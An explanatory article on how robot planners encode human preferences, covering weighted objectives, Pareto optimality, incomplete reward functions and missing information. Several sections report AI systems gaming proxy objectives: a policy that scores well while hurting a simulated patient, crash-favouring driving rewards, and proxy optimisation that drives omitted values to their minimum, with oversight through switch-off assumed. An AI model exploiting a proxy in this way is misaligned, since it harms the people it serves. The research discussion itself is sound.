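# Specifying human preferences for robot planning: incomplete objectives and multi-objective methods

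## How a robot planner uses an objective function

A robot planner is a program that decides what a robot should do before it acts, such as which corridor a delivery robot should take, how an arm should carry a full cup across a kitchen, or in what order a household robot should lay a table. Usually many courses of action would get the job done, so the planner needs a way to rank them. Engineers write a formula that scores every course of action, as a stand-in for the wishes of the people the robot serves, and the planner searches for the course of action with the best score it can find.

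### What goes in and what comes out

LaValle's *Planning Algorithms*, a standard textbook, describes a planning problem as a set of possible states, a set of actions with a rule for how each one changes the state, a starting state, one or more goal states, and a criterion for judging the result. For a robot crossing a flat, the states are positions on a map, the actions are movements, and the goal is a spot beside the kitchen table. Constraints limit what counts as a solution. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, combine obstacles and speed limits into one forbidden region and accept only trajectories that reach the goal without entering it.

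The planner returns a plan, which is a path, trajectory or course of action that the robot could carry out. If the actions depend on what happens along the way (for example, waiting if a door is shut and otherwise going through), the plan is usually called a policy.

A plan is feasible if it reaches the goal without breaking a constraint, and optimal if it is the best feasible plan by some criterion. LaValle's book is mostly about feasibility, partly because optimal plans are hard to compute and partly because in many applications "it is difficult to even formulate the right criterion".

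If the map is a network of points and links, the planner can use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the path with the lowest total objective value. For robots whose momentum matters, planners often grow a tree of simulated motions from the starting point, trying random controls and keeping the branches with lower objective values. Many systems also work in stages. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a motion planner that first finds a coarse collision-free path and a second program that refines it into a smooth trajectory the robot can physically follow. Some systems now use machine learning. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) covers systems in which a learned model makes the navigation decisions itself, and others in which it assists a conventional planner or runs alongside one.

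### Objectives, objective functions and utility functions

An objective is a measured quantity that matters in judging a plan, such as travel time or distance from obstacles. Many robotics papers call it a feature. The objective function is the formula that the planner minimises or maximises, and it usually combines several objectives.

The *Optimization Objectives Tutorial* for the Open Motion Planning Library (OMPL), a free collection of planning algorithms, gives the example of a robot that has to get past a round obstacle. If the planner minimises path length alone, the path runs very close to the obstacle. The tutorial therefore defines a clearance cost, which is the sum along the path of one divided by the distance to the nearest obstacle. It sets the objective function to ten times the path length plus the clearance cost. The resulting path keeps some distance from the obstacle, though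 less than it would if clearance were the only objective.

Working robots use longer formulas of the same kind. *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller* documents the part of Nav2, an open-source navigation system for mobile robots, that chooses the robot's next few seconds of motion. By default, the controller generates 1,000 random variations on the current motion, each covering the next 2.8 seconds, and scores them with a set of "critics". Each critic is a term in the objective function and has its own weight: 5.0 for closing in on the goal, 10.0 for staying aligned with the planned path, and 5.0 for driving forwards instead of reversing. One critic adds a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision, so the controller handles collisions with a very large penalty where other planners use a constraint. The controller then blends the candidates, giving the most weight to those with the lowest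 total penalties. None of the listed critics measures noise or disturbance to the people in the room. Engineers can write extra critics, but the developers hope that most users will retune the defaults lightly if at all, so a household's robot can easily end up using default weights without anyone asking the household what it prefers.

A utility function is also a formula, but it represents how much the person values an outcome, whether or not the robot has access to the function. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that the literature also calls it a scalarisation function. This usage makes it harder to distinguish what the person values from what the robot computes, and the two formulas need separate names because they can differ.

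### Three routes and no winner

Suppose a household robot has to carry a parcel from the front door to the study and can take three routes. Route A goes straight through the living room, where the family is talking. Route B goes slowly around the edge of that room. Route C avoids the room by a long detour. The two objectives are to minimize travel time, in minutes, and to minimize disturbance.

| Route | Minutes | Disturbance |
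|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 1 |

A clock can measure the minutes, but the disturbance score has to come from people. For example, participants in *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) watched animated top-down views of a robot moving among pedestrians and rated its social disturbance on a five-point scale.

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, which is the usual one. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other available plan dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of objective values that the Pareto-optimal plans reach, here the three pairs (1, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 1).

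All three routes pass the test. A is five minutes faster than B but four points more disturbing. B is four minutes faster than C but five points more disturbing. A is nine minutes faster than C but nine points more disturbing. A fourth route with values (7, 7) would fail because B is both faster and less disturbing, so nobody who wants less time and less disturbance would have a reason to choose it.

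The dominance test can eliminate bad plans, sometimes a great many of them. In LaValle's *Multiobjective optimization* (2020), a driver crossing Pennsylvania picks a whole-number speed between 50 and 100 miles per hour, wants to save both time and money, and is certain to pay a fine that rises in steps with speed. Driving at 57 carries the same fine as driving at 56 and takes less time, so 57 dominates 56. Only five of the 51 speeds remain, the fastest at each fine level. Razzaq and colleagues use a slightly different definition, which requires the better plan to be strictly better on every objective. Under that rule 57 would not dominate 56, since the fine is the same.

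The driver chooses among the five remaining speeds. In other problems the test removes nothing, because every gain on one objective brings a loss on the other, which makes every plan Pareto-optimal. The test also removes none of the three delivery routes. More computation can't determine which route is best, because that depends on the customer's preference. A family with a sleeping baby would rightly take C, and someone waiting for urgent medicine would rightly take A.

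### Turning several costs into one

Most planners need a single number to compare. Scalarisation is any rule that turns several objective values into one, and the commonest rule is the weighted sum. For a plan $p$ with objective values $f_1(p), \dots, f_n(p)$, the score is

$$J(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i(p), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

The weights $w_i$ set the rate at which the planner trades one objective for another. Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* that the weights can be scaled to add up to 1, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

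Put a weight of 0.7 on minutes and 0.3 on disturbance. Route A then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, B scores 6.0 and C scores 7.3, so the planner returns A. Swap the weights and the scores of A and C swap too: C wins with 3.7. (B wins in neither case, and in fact no weights would select it.)

Regret is how much worse the chosen plan is, by the person's own utility, than the best available plan. In the same example, suppose the person's real weights are 0.3 on minutes and 0.7 on disturbance, but the robot plans with 0.7 and 0.3 and takes route A. Under the person's real weights, the penalty is 7.3 for A and 3.7 for C, so the regret is 3.6.

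Weighted sums are popular partly because they are simple to use. On a network of links, the planner gives each link one combined cost and runs an ordinary shortest-path search. LaValle (2020), in *Scalarization*, also notes that a plan which minimises a weighted sum with all weights positive is always Pareto-optimal. But a planner that works this way returns only one plan, and gives no easy way to find out what the alternatives were.

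A single score also hides the reasons for the robot's choice. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase, and an owner who asks why it did not swerve. With a single score, the robot could only answer that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. If the objectives were kept separate, it could answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then object that the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, or that the estimate was right but they would gladly have accepted the risk.

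### When the preference enters

A preference can enter before planning, after planning or during it.

Someone sets the weights before planning, and the planner returns one plan. Usually an engineer assigns rewards and penalties, runs the robot, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this process is "semi-blind" because the engineer sees only the behaviours produced by the weights tried, and has to guess both what the user wants and what changing a weight will do. In a power plant, for example, doubling the reward for output need not double the output. Users can also set the weights themselves, in ordinary language. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a system that converts such statements into numerical weights, and reports tests on a real robot in an office, a home kitchen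 and a supermarket. In the home, giving priority to efficiency produced the shortest route.

When a person chooses after planning, the planner first computes many or all of the Pareto-optimal plans, and nobody has to state a weight. In the delivery example, the owner would look at the table and pick a row. Hayes and colleagues describe a traveller who makes the same journey every day but occasionally has an important meeting to reach or a companion to consider. With a set of plans already computed, the traveller can switch plans without starting again. This approach requires more computation, and the person has to look through the options.

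During planning, the robot learns the person's preferences gradually, through questions and corrections. The household robot in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024) repeatedly asks its user questions, such as whether to put the fruit on the table before fetching the rest of the dishes. One argument for asking at this stage is that preferences collected in advance may concern situations the planner never reaches. *Preference-Guided Planning* (2018) compared a planner that asks as it searches with one that receives all its preferences upfront. In almost every test domain, the preferences gathered during the search were used, and changed the planner's decisions, more often than those supplied beforehand, although the difference was negligible in two domains. A person can also correct the robot without being asked, for example by pushing its arm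 away from the laptop, and the robot then adjusts its weights to fit the correction.

These timings can be mixed. For example, a person may choose a plan from a set, look at it more closely, and then realise that the objectives themselves need changing.

### Three ways the formula can misrepresent a person

The simplest error in a coded objective function is badly chosen weights, which can be fixed by choosing better ones. The function can also misrepresent a person's preferences in three ways that changing the weights does not, in general, fix.

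The first is a missing objective, something the person cares about that is not in the formula. A robot vacuum cleaner that minimises time and battery use will clean outside the nursery during the baby's nap, because its objective function does not include noise. In the delivery example, removing the disturbance column from the table would make A look clearly best. Feedback from the person does not necessarily help. In simulations for *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a learning method that lacked one of three relevant features did worse as people answered more questions, because it treated their answers as evidence about the two features it had.

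Missing information is a different problem, in which the person's preference depends on a fact that the robot does not have. For example, a robot's objective function may include a term for disturbing sleepers. If the robot cannot detect that someone who works nights is asleep behind the bedroom door, it will compute the wrong value for that term and may vacuum the hall at noon.

A formula can also include every objective, with correct values for all of them, and still combine them in the wrong way. Someone waiting for a hot dinner may not mind whether it takes two minutes or eight, but may mind a lot once it has gone cold. A weighted sum can't represent this because it adds the same penalty for every minute.

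A planning library may be unable to represent the exact objective an engineer wants. OMPL's *Optimal Planning* explains that the library stores a path's cost as one number, so it cannot exactly combine minimizing path length with maximizing minimum clearance. That would require tracking both the length so far and the closest approach so far. The documentation suggests an approximation that sums a clearance cost along the path, but this expresses a slightly different preference. The planner can then choose a path that passes very close to one obstacle if the rest of the path is open, which the owner of a vase on a narrow stand would not want.

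## Objectives that omit something the person cares about

When the formula omits an objective, the planner treats all possible values of that objective as equally good. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose objective function rewards progress towards the destination but leaves out the passengers' experience. The car may accelerate harshly, since a smoother ride would not raise its score.

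Much of the research on missing objectives comes from reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a policy by trying actions and seeing how they score. Researchers in that field call the objective function a reward function.

### Why designers leave objectives out

Sometimes a designer doesn't think of an objective. Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of things that matter in driving, including fuel, vehicle wear, obeying the law and effects on people outside the car. Passengers, cyclists, manufacturers and regulators would weigh these differently, as would people in different regions. Official measures such as miles per collision cover only distance and the number of one kind of bad event.

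In other cases the designer knows about the objective but has no good way to measure it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out that an engineer can reasonably reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. Listing objectives also takes time and money, so a designer may stop even though there are probably more to find.

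Multi-objective methods keep the objectives separate, but they can still omit something the person cares about. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that to serve everyone a system affects, the set of objectives has to include every aspect of the problem that any of those people considers relevant. Most work in the field handles only two to four objectives.

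Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the designer with someone writing a contract. In economics, a complete contingent contract fixes what a worker receives for every action in every state of the world, which aligns the worker's incentives perfectly with the employer's aims. People can rarely write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

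Contracts and reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Nobody can foresee everything, and more drafting costs more money. Courts can't verify some terms, and engineers don't know how to implement some rewards. People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more, much as a designer may release a robot intending to revise its reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible input-output pair.

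Human workers cope with incomplete contracts better than robots do. Suppose an employer pays someone for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply an implied term against breaking things. If she broke the vase, she could lose money, her job or her reputation, and she would probably feel bad about it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

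Economists have also found that rewarding whatever is easy to measure can be a mistake. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. By the same reasoning, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a designer who cannot reliably reward courteous driving may need to weaken the reward for speed.

### How hand-written reward functions go wrong

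Published reward functions contain errors more basic than a forgotten objective. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of them, they could compare the score of a trip in which the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway with the score for staying parked. Seven of the nine functions score the trip that crashes higher. The fault here seems to lie more in the weights than in a missing objective. None of the nine requires the car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, though that standard shouldn't apply to one of them, which was for a racing video game. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

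In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to design a reward function for a simulated agent on a small grid containing food and water. The agent's task was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

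Just over half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Most (83%) had ranked the four states by how good each seemed, often without working out how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made drinking water indefinitely the best policy. Many of the faulty functions worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners and failed only when they were in opposite corners, so a designer who tested only adjacent corners would have missed the problem. The study used one toy task in a one-hour session, and nearly all the participants were students, so the percentages may not apply to professional teams.

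Language models can now write reward functions, which saves much of the labour, but these functions can still omit things the person cares about. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that use language models in this way. In one of its test tasks, a simulated robot scratches a patient's itch. One learned policy scored well on the task's standard reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. It scored badly on a separate measure of the patient's preferences.

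People may not notice such a fault by watching the robot. Two of the researchers rated videos for whether the robot had done its job, and on these assistive tasks their ratings correlated only weakly (0.36) with the benchmark's scores, probably because force is hard to see. Two raters are weak evidence about people in general, but we don't need a larger sample to know that people would object to a force of 3 kilonewtons.

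### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

The harm from an omission depends on what the robot can trade away. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a mathematical model. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. Each attribute is an objective measured on a scale where more is better, so the person's utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises.

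Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The robot receives a proxy objective function that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$. It then changes the world gradually, within these limits, to maximize the proxy score.

Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its floor. Suppose the robot has finished, but quiet, which the proxy omits, is still above its floor. Because $C$ rises with every attribute, giving up a little quiet would free resources that the robot could use to increase tidiness, which the proxy includes. The new state would be possible and would have a higher proxy score, so the robot could not have finished.

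The paper's example is a system that recommends online content, but the same formulas can describe a household robot. Let the four attributes be tidiness, punctual meals, quiet and care of belongings. Utility is their sum, and none can fall below zero. Their squares can total at most 100, so each further point of an attribute uses up more of that total than the last. The robot's proxy is tidiness plus punctual meals.

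| Stage | Tidiness | Meals | Quiet | Belongings | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot helps, because the house is quiet but filthy and a little noise allows a lot of cleaning. After the state (5, 5, 5, 5), further cleaning does more harm than good, although the household is no worse off than at the start until the attributes reach (7, 7, 1, 1). Nearly all of the drop in utility below its starting level comes from roughly the last one per cent of the gain in the proxy score, which lowers utility from 16 to 14.1.

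The robot would also end with a utility of 14.1 if the proxy mentioned any other pair of attributes. But if the proxy mentioned three of the four, the robot would end near (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), with a utility of 17.3. That is higher than its starting utility, even though the proxy is incomplete and the robot has optimised it fully.

### How bad the result can get

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Choose any level of utility $u$, however low, and consider the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ to the person:

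$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}.$$

Suppose this set is compact for every $u$, which means that it contains its boundary and does not extend to infinity. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the person's utility below $u$, provided that the lower bound on an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some $u$, the robot can optimise some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

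Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least $u$. If the floors are low enough, the robot can start from that state and raise the proxy score by reducing an unmentioned attribute a little further. The states with the highest proxy scores are therefore all worth less than $u$.

For example, suppose tidiness $x$ and quiet $y$ share a budget, $x + y \le 10$, and the proxy measures only tidiness. If utility is $x + y$, the feasible states with utility at or above any fixed level below 10 form an unbounded strip, and the robot can trade quiet for tidiness indefinitely without making the person worse off. If utility is instead $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, each attribute matters more as it shrinks, and the corresponding set is compact. Starting from (5, 5), where utility is about −0.01, the robot lowers quiet to its minimum to maximize tidiness. Utility falls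 to about −1 if that minimum is 0, −7.4 if it is −2, and −148 if it is −5.

(The household example can't show a loss of this kind. With a limit on squares, a value of −5 uses as much of the budget as a value of 5, so the robot gains nothing by going below zero.)

### When an incomplete objective function is harmless

The model assumes that reducing any unmentioned attribute always frees a resource the robot can use to improve a mentioned one. In a home, attributes often do compete for time, battery charge and floor space. But letting the kitchen get cold doesn't help a robot tidy faster, and some objectives improve together. Driving slowly makes less noise and breaks fewer things, so a formula that mentions only breakages also reduces noise somewhat.

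The floors also matter, because a real robot can do only so much damage in a given task. Suppose that the person's total cost for a plan $p$ is $g(p) + m(p)$, where $g$ is the part in the robot's objective function and $m$ is the missing part. The robot picks the plan $\hat{p}$ with the lowest $g$, while the best plan for the person is $p^*$. Since $g(\hat{p}) \le g(p^*)$,

$$\text{regret} = g(\hat{p}) - g(p^*) + m(\hat{p}) - m(p^*) \le m(\hat{p}) - m(p^*).$$

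Regret therefore cannot exceed the spread of the missing cost across the available plans. In the parcel delivery example, for a customer who puts a weight of 0.7 on disturbance, the missing cost ranges from 0.7 to 7, so the regret from leaving disturbance out is at most 6.3. The actual regret is 3.6. When an arm moves one cup across a clear table at a capped speed, every plan takes a few seconds and makes about the same noise, so leaving noise out causes almost no regret. The same omission matters much more for a robot that runs all day and can choose when and where to work.

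The assumption of unlimited optimisation is the least realistic one for present-day household robots. The robot in the four-attribute example would have done well if it had been unable to get past the halfway point. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove more generally that, under a mild condition, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation does better than acting with no information, even if the designer can convey very little about what people want.

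Marklund and colleagues are much more pessimistic about extremely capable systems. Their argument covers any fixed objective function that scores outcomes, whether its fault is a missing objective or something else. To keep average utility above a safety threshold $V$, the objective function must carry at least roughly

$$\frac{V}{p}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

bits of information about the person's preferences. Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that reflects how well the person fares when the system optimises an arbitrary objective function, and $p$ is the best chance such a system has, averaged over environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome. Since most outcomes are out of reach in any given environment, $p$ is tiny, and the designer has to identify a huge number of safe outcomes to be sure that one is attainable.

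The proof assumes that the value of one outcome can't be used to predict the value of another. Household preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes noise at noon probably dislikes it at one o'clock too. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the system can generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes, and argue that the requirement would probably still be enormous.

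Other researchers treat the gap between proxy and goal statistically. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases in which over-optimising a measure is useless from cases in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap takes extreme values, and that harm is more likely when extremes are frequent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that the gap is independent of the goal, and find that this does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both the gap and the goal are rare.

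### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the robot keep every attribute that the proxy objective omits at its starting value. The designer sets the proxy equal to the person's utility with those attributes held fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility.

In the household example, holding quiet and belongings fixed at 7 is safe but useless, because the starting state (1, 1, 7, 7) already uses the whole budget and the robot can't improve anything. If the household started at (1, 1, 5, 5), almost half the budget would be unused, and the robot could reach the best possible state by raising tidiness and meals to 5 each.

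Building a robot that preserves things nobody has listed is also hard. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the surroundings in general, but moving boxes is itself a change, and sometimes the person would accept the damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need.

The second remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot can be wasteful. A wasteful robot might eliminate all quiet in the house for a slight gain in tidiness before the first check, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only as far as the gain in the proxy requires.

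The person also has to choose the right attributes to mention, which are those with the highest sensitivity:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

This is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute $i$. In the household example it equals $1/(2s_i)$, so at the start it is 0.5 for tidiness and meals and 0.07 for quiet and belongings. Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy includes the $J$ most sensitive attributes and the robot is efficient, any increase in the proxy also increases utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its present state.

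The person can repeat this as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks and does not interfere with updates. The guarantee no longer holds when the top $J + 1$ sensitivities are equal, which in the example happens at (5, 5, 5, 5). The proofs also assume that utility has diminishing returns and that resource costs do not fall as attributes grow. Perhaps the most demanding assumption is that people know their own sensitivities, including those for objectives they may not have thought about.

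Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant. From (1, 1, 7, 7), trading quiet for tidiness leads to (5, 1, 5, 7) (utility 18), and then trading belongings for meals leads to (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible state, but it requires the demanding assumptions of both remedies.

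*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) offers a more practical way to revise a reward function, by searching for test environments that might expose its errors before the robot is deployed. In experiments with a simulated designer, this led to better reward functions than choosing environments at random or by how hard they looked. In one useful environment, a nearly empty road with two human-driven vehicles, the reward function being tested led the autonomous car to crash.

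## Preferences that depend on information the robot lacks

A robot can choose a bad plan even when its objective function includes everything the person cares about, because it doesn't know a fact that determines which plan is better. Suppose a robot is carrying laundry to the far end of a house. It can go past a child's bedroom, which takes 2 minutes, or along the hallway, which takes 5. The parents want the laundry delivered quickly and the child left to sleep. The objective function covers both wishes, with a penalty of 20 for waking the child. If the child is asleep, the robot will wake them by passing the bedroom, but the door is shut and the robot can't tell whether the child is asleep.

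Here the robot lacks a fact rather than an objective, so an engineer can't fix the problem by adding an objective to the formula. The robot has to get the fact from a sensor, a question, or a remark by someone in the house.

### What the fact is worth

Write the person's utility as $u(p, z)$, where $p$ is the plan and $z$ is the fact the robot cannot observe. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use a utility of this form and call $z$ "hidden context". A robot that knows only how likely each value of $z$ is can at best choose the plan with the highest average utility. A robot that knows $z$ can choose the best plan in each case. The difference between the two is the value of the information, and it is never negative:

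$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\max_p u(p,z)\big] - \max_p \mathbb{E}_z\big[u(p,z)\big].$$

Suppose the child is asleep on 30% of trips. With utility as the negative of cost, the costs are:

| Route | Child awake (0.7) | Child asleep (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the bedroom | 2 | 22 | 8 |
| Hallway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Whichever is better | 2 | 5 | 2.9 |

The uninformed robot always takes the hallway, at a cost of 5. An informed robot's cost averages 2.9, so the information saves 2.1 per trip on average. All of the saving comes from trips when the child is awake, because the uninformed robot then wastes three minutes. Given what the uninformed robot knows, the hallway is still the right choice unless the probability that the child is asleep falls below 0.15, when the bedroom route becomes better.

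Changing the weights can't recover the 2.1. The robot's best estimate of the disturbance on the bedroom route is 0.3 × 20 = 6. If an engineer multiplies that term by a weight $w$, the bedroom route scores $2 + 6w$ against 5 for the hallway, so the robot always passes the bedroom when $w$ is below 0.5 and never does when $w$ is above 0.5. A more complicated formula can't recover the 2.1 either, because the robot's choice can't depend on whether the child is asleep if its inputs are the same in both cases.

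Sometimes the robot can observe the relevant fact, but its formula doesn't use it. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that can safely pass over a cold stove but not a hot one. Any fixed weight on distance from the stove is wrong in one case or the other. The paper's method replaces the raw distance with one that also depends on the stove's heat, so that when the stove is off, every distance counts the same. The person's general preference for safety over speed can stay the same. In simulations, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, and 12 people in a user study taught it their own preferences. But it works only if the robot has a reading of the stove's temperature.

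### Why watching people choose is not enough

Suppose the parents, who know whether the child is asleep, choose the route for a few months, and the robot records only their choices. They pick the bedroom route 70% of the time. Using a standard method for learning from comparisons, the robot would conclude that the bedroom route is better and always take it. Its average cost would be 8, which is higher than it would have been without the data.

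Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens generally. When a hidden fact affects people's choices, the standard method ranks options by Borda count, an option's average chance of being preferred to the others. They also prove that no algorithm given only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. In the house example, if waking the child cost 4 instead of 20, the parents would make exactly the same choices, but the bedroom route's average cost would be 3.2, and a robot that knew nothing more should take it.

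Their partial remedy is to learn a spread of possible scores for each option instead of just one. A wide spread suggests that something unrecorded affects the choices. They tested this on ratings of chatbot answers, some collected for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the two sets were separate, but only 53% when they were mixed. A robot could treat a wide spread as a reason to ask a question.

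### When to ask

In the laundry example, asking a parent is worthwhile if the penalty for interrupting is less than 2.1. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, an assistant that makes this kind of calculation. It keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's possible answers, and estimates how well it could act after each one. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for making the user read and answer, is better than that of acting immediately.

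This rule differs from asking the question that would reduce uncertainty the most. If boxes blocked the way past the bedroom, asking about the child would still remove uncertainty, but the robot would take the hallway whatever the answer.

On a benchmark of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. However, a language model played the user, and real parents may be out of the room or give vague answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that asking first often brings no benefit when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards, though that wouldn't apply to a mistake like waking a child.

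### Guidance about space the robot cannot see

A person can also steer the robot without stating the missing fact. *Human-Guided Motion Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Quintero-Peña, Chamzas and colleagues, 2022) presents BLIND, a planner for robots that perceive only part of their surroundings. In one task, a robot arm must pick up an object inside a box that is mostly hidden from its camera. In the other, the robot moves an object from a dishwasher to a sink. It has information about the kitchen's shape but can't sense the dangerous heat above the stove.

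BLIND first plans several sample motions with its incomplete map and joins them into a network. It finds the best path through the network, turns that path into a smooth arm motion, and shows the motion to the person before the robot moves. The person either accepts it or marks each segment as good or bad. BLIND then revises its weights on features such as the position of the robot's hand and proposes another motion. The attempt counts as a failure if the person has to critique more than 20 motions.

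In 100 simulated runs of each task, BLIND succeeded 90% of the time with the box and 72% with the stove. An ordinary planner that ignored the unseen hazards succeeded 46% and 22% of the time. BLIND needed to show about three motions per run for the box and seven for the stove. Repeated attempts alone don't explain the improvement, because a version that set its weights at random did no better than the ordinary planner.

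These figures are probably optimistic for real users. In the simulations, a collision checker with complete knowledge of the scene took the human's place, so every critique was correct. One of the researchers acted as the human user in a demonstration on a physical robot, and the team left a study with other users for future work.

BLIND also learns which movements are bad without learning why. In the stove task its features are the coordinates of the robot's hand, with no variable for heat. If the robot reused the learned weights after the stove had cooled, it would still make the detour.

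### Reports from a search operator

Search robots face a similar problem on a larger scale, and researchers have developed ways for them to use reports that may be wrong. In *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021), a drone searches for a moving target with help from a remote operator who can watch surveillance cameras. The operator sends short structured statements, such as that the target is near the pond, and can sketch new landmarks on the map. The drone treats the operator as an imperfect sensor and combines these statements with its own camera readings to update the probability that the target is in each place. It can also ask the operator questions, which its planner evaluates alongside possible movements. In a simulated search with human participants, the drone caught the target about twice as often, on average, with the operator's help as it did alone.

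The same calculation applies in the house if an older brother tells the robot whether the child is asleep and is right 90% of the time. If he says "awake", the probability that the child is asleep drops from 0.3 to about 0.05, and the robot goes past the bedroom. If he says "asleep", it rises to about 0.8, and the robot takes the hallway. The average cost is 3.6, so his report reduces the cost by about 1.4, compared with 2.1 for a perfectly reliable report.

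Operators also have views about how to search. In *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search*, Ray, Laouar and colleagues (2023) gave five rescuers in Colorado the case of a missing fisherman. Each rescuer named priorities such as trails, sketched areas on a paper map, and marked places for the drone to visit or avoid. The system converted these inputs into a reward for each 100-metre square. The drone collected a square's reward the first time it visited, lost 1 point per step, and gained 1,000 points for finding the man.

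In simulations the drone found him in 57.6% of runs. A conventional system, which flew to the marked points and then swept the sketched areas in parallel lines, found him in 39.1%. The gain ranged from 5 to 31 percentage points depending on whose inputs the drone used. Ray and colleagues also report that their planner collected about 15 times as much reward per step. That comparison is weaker evidence because only their planner was designed to maximise that reward.

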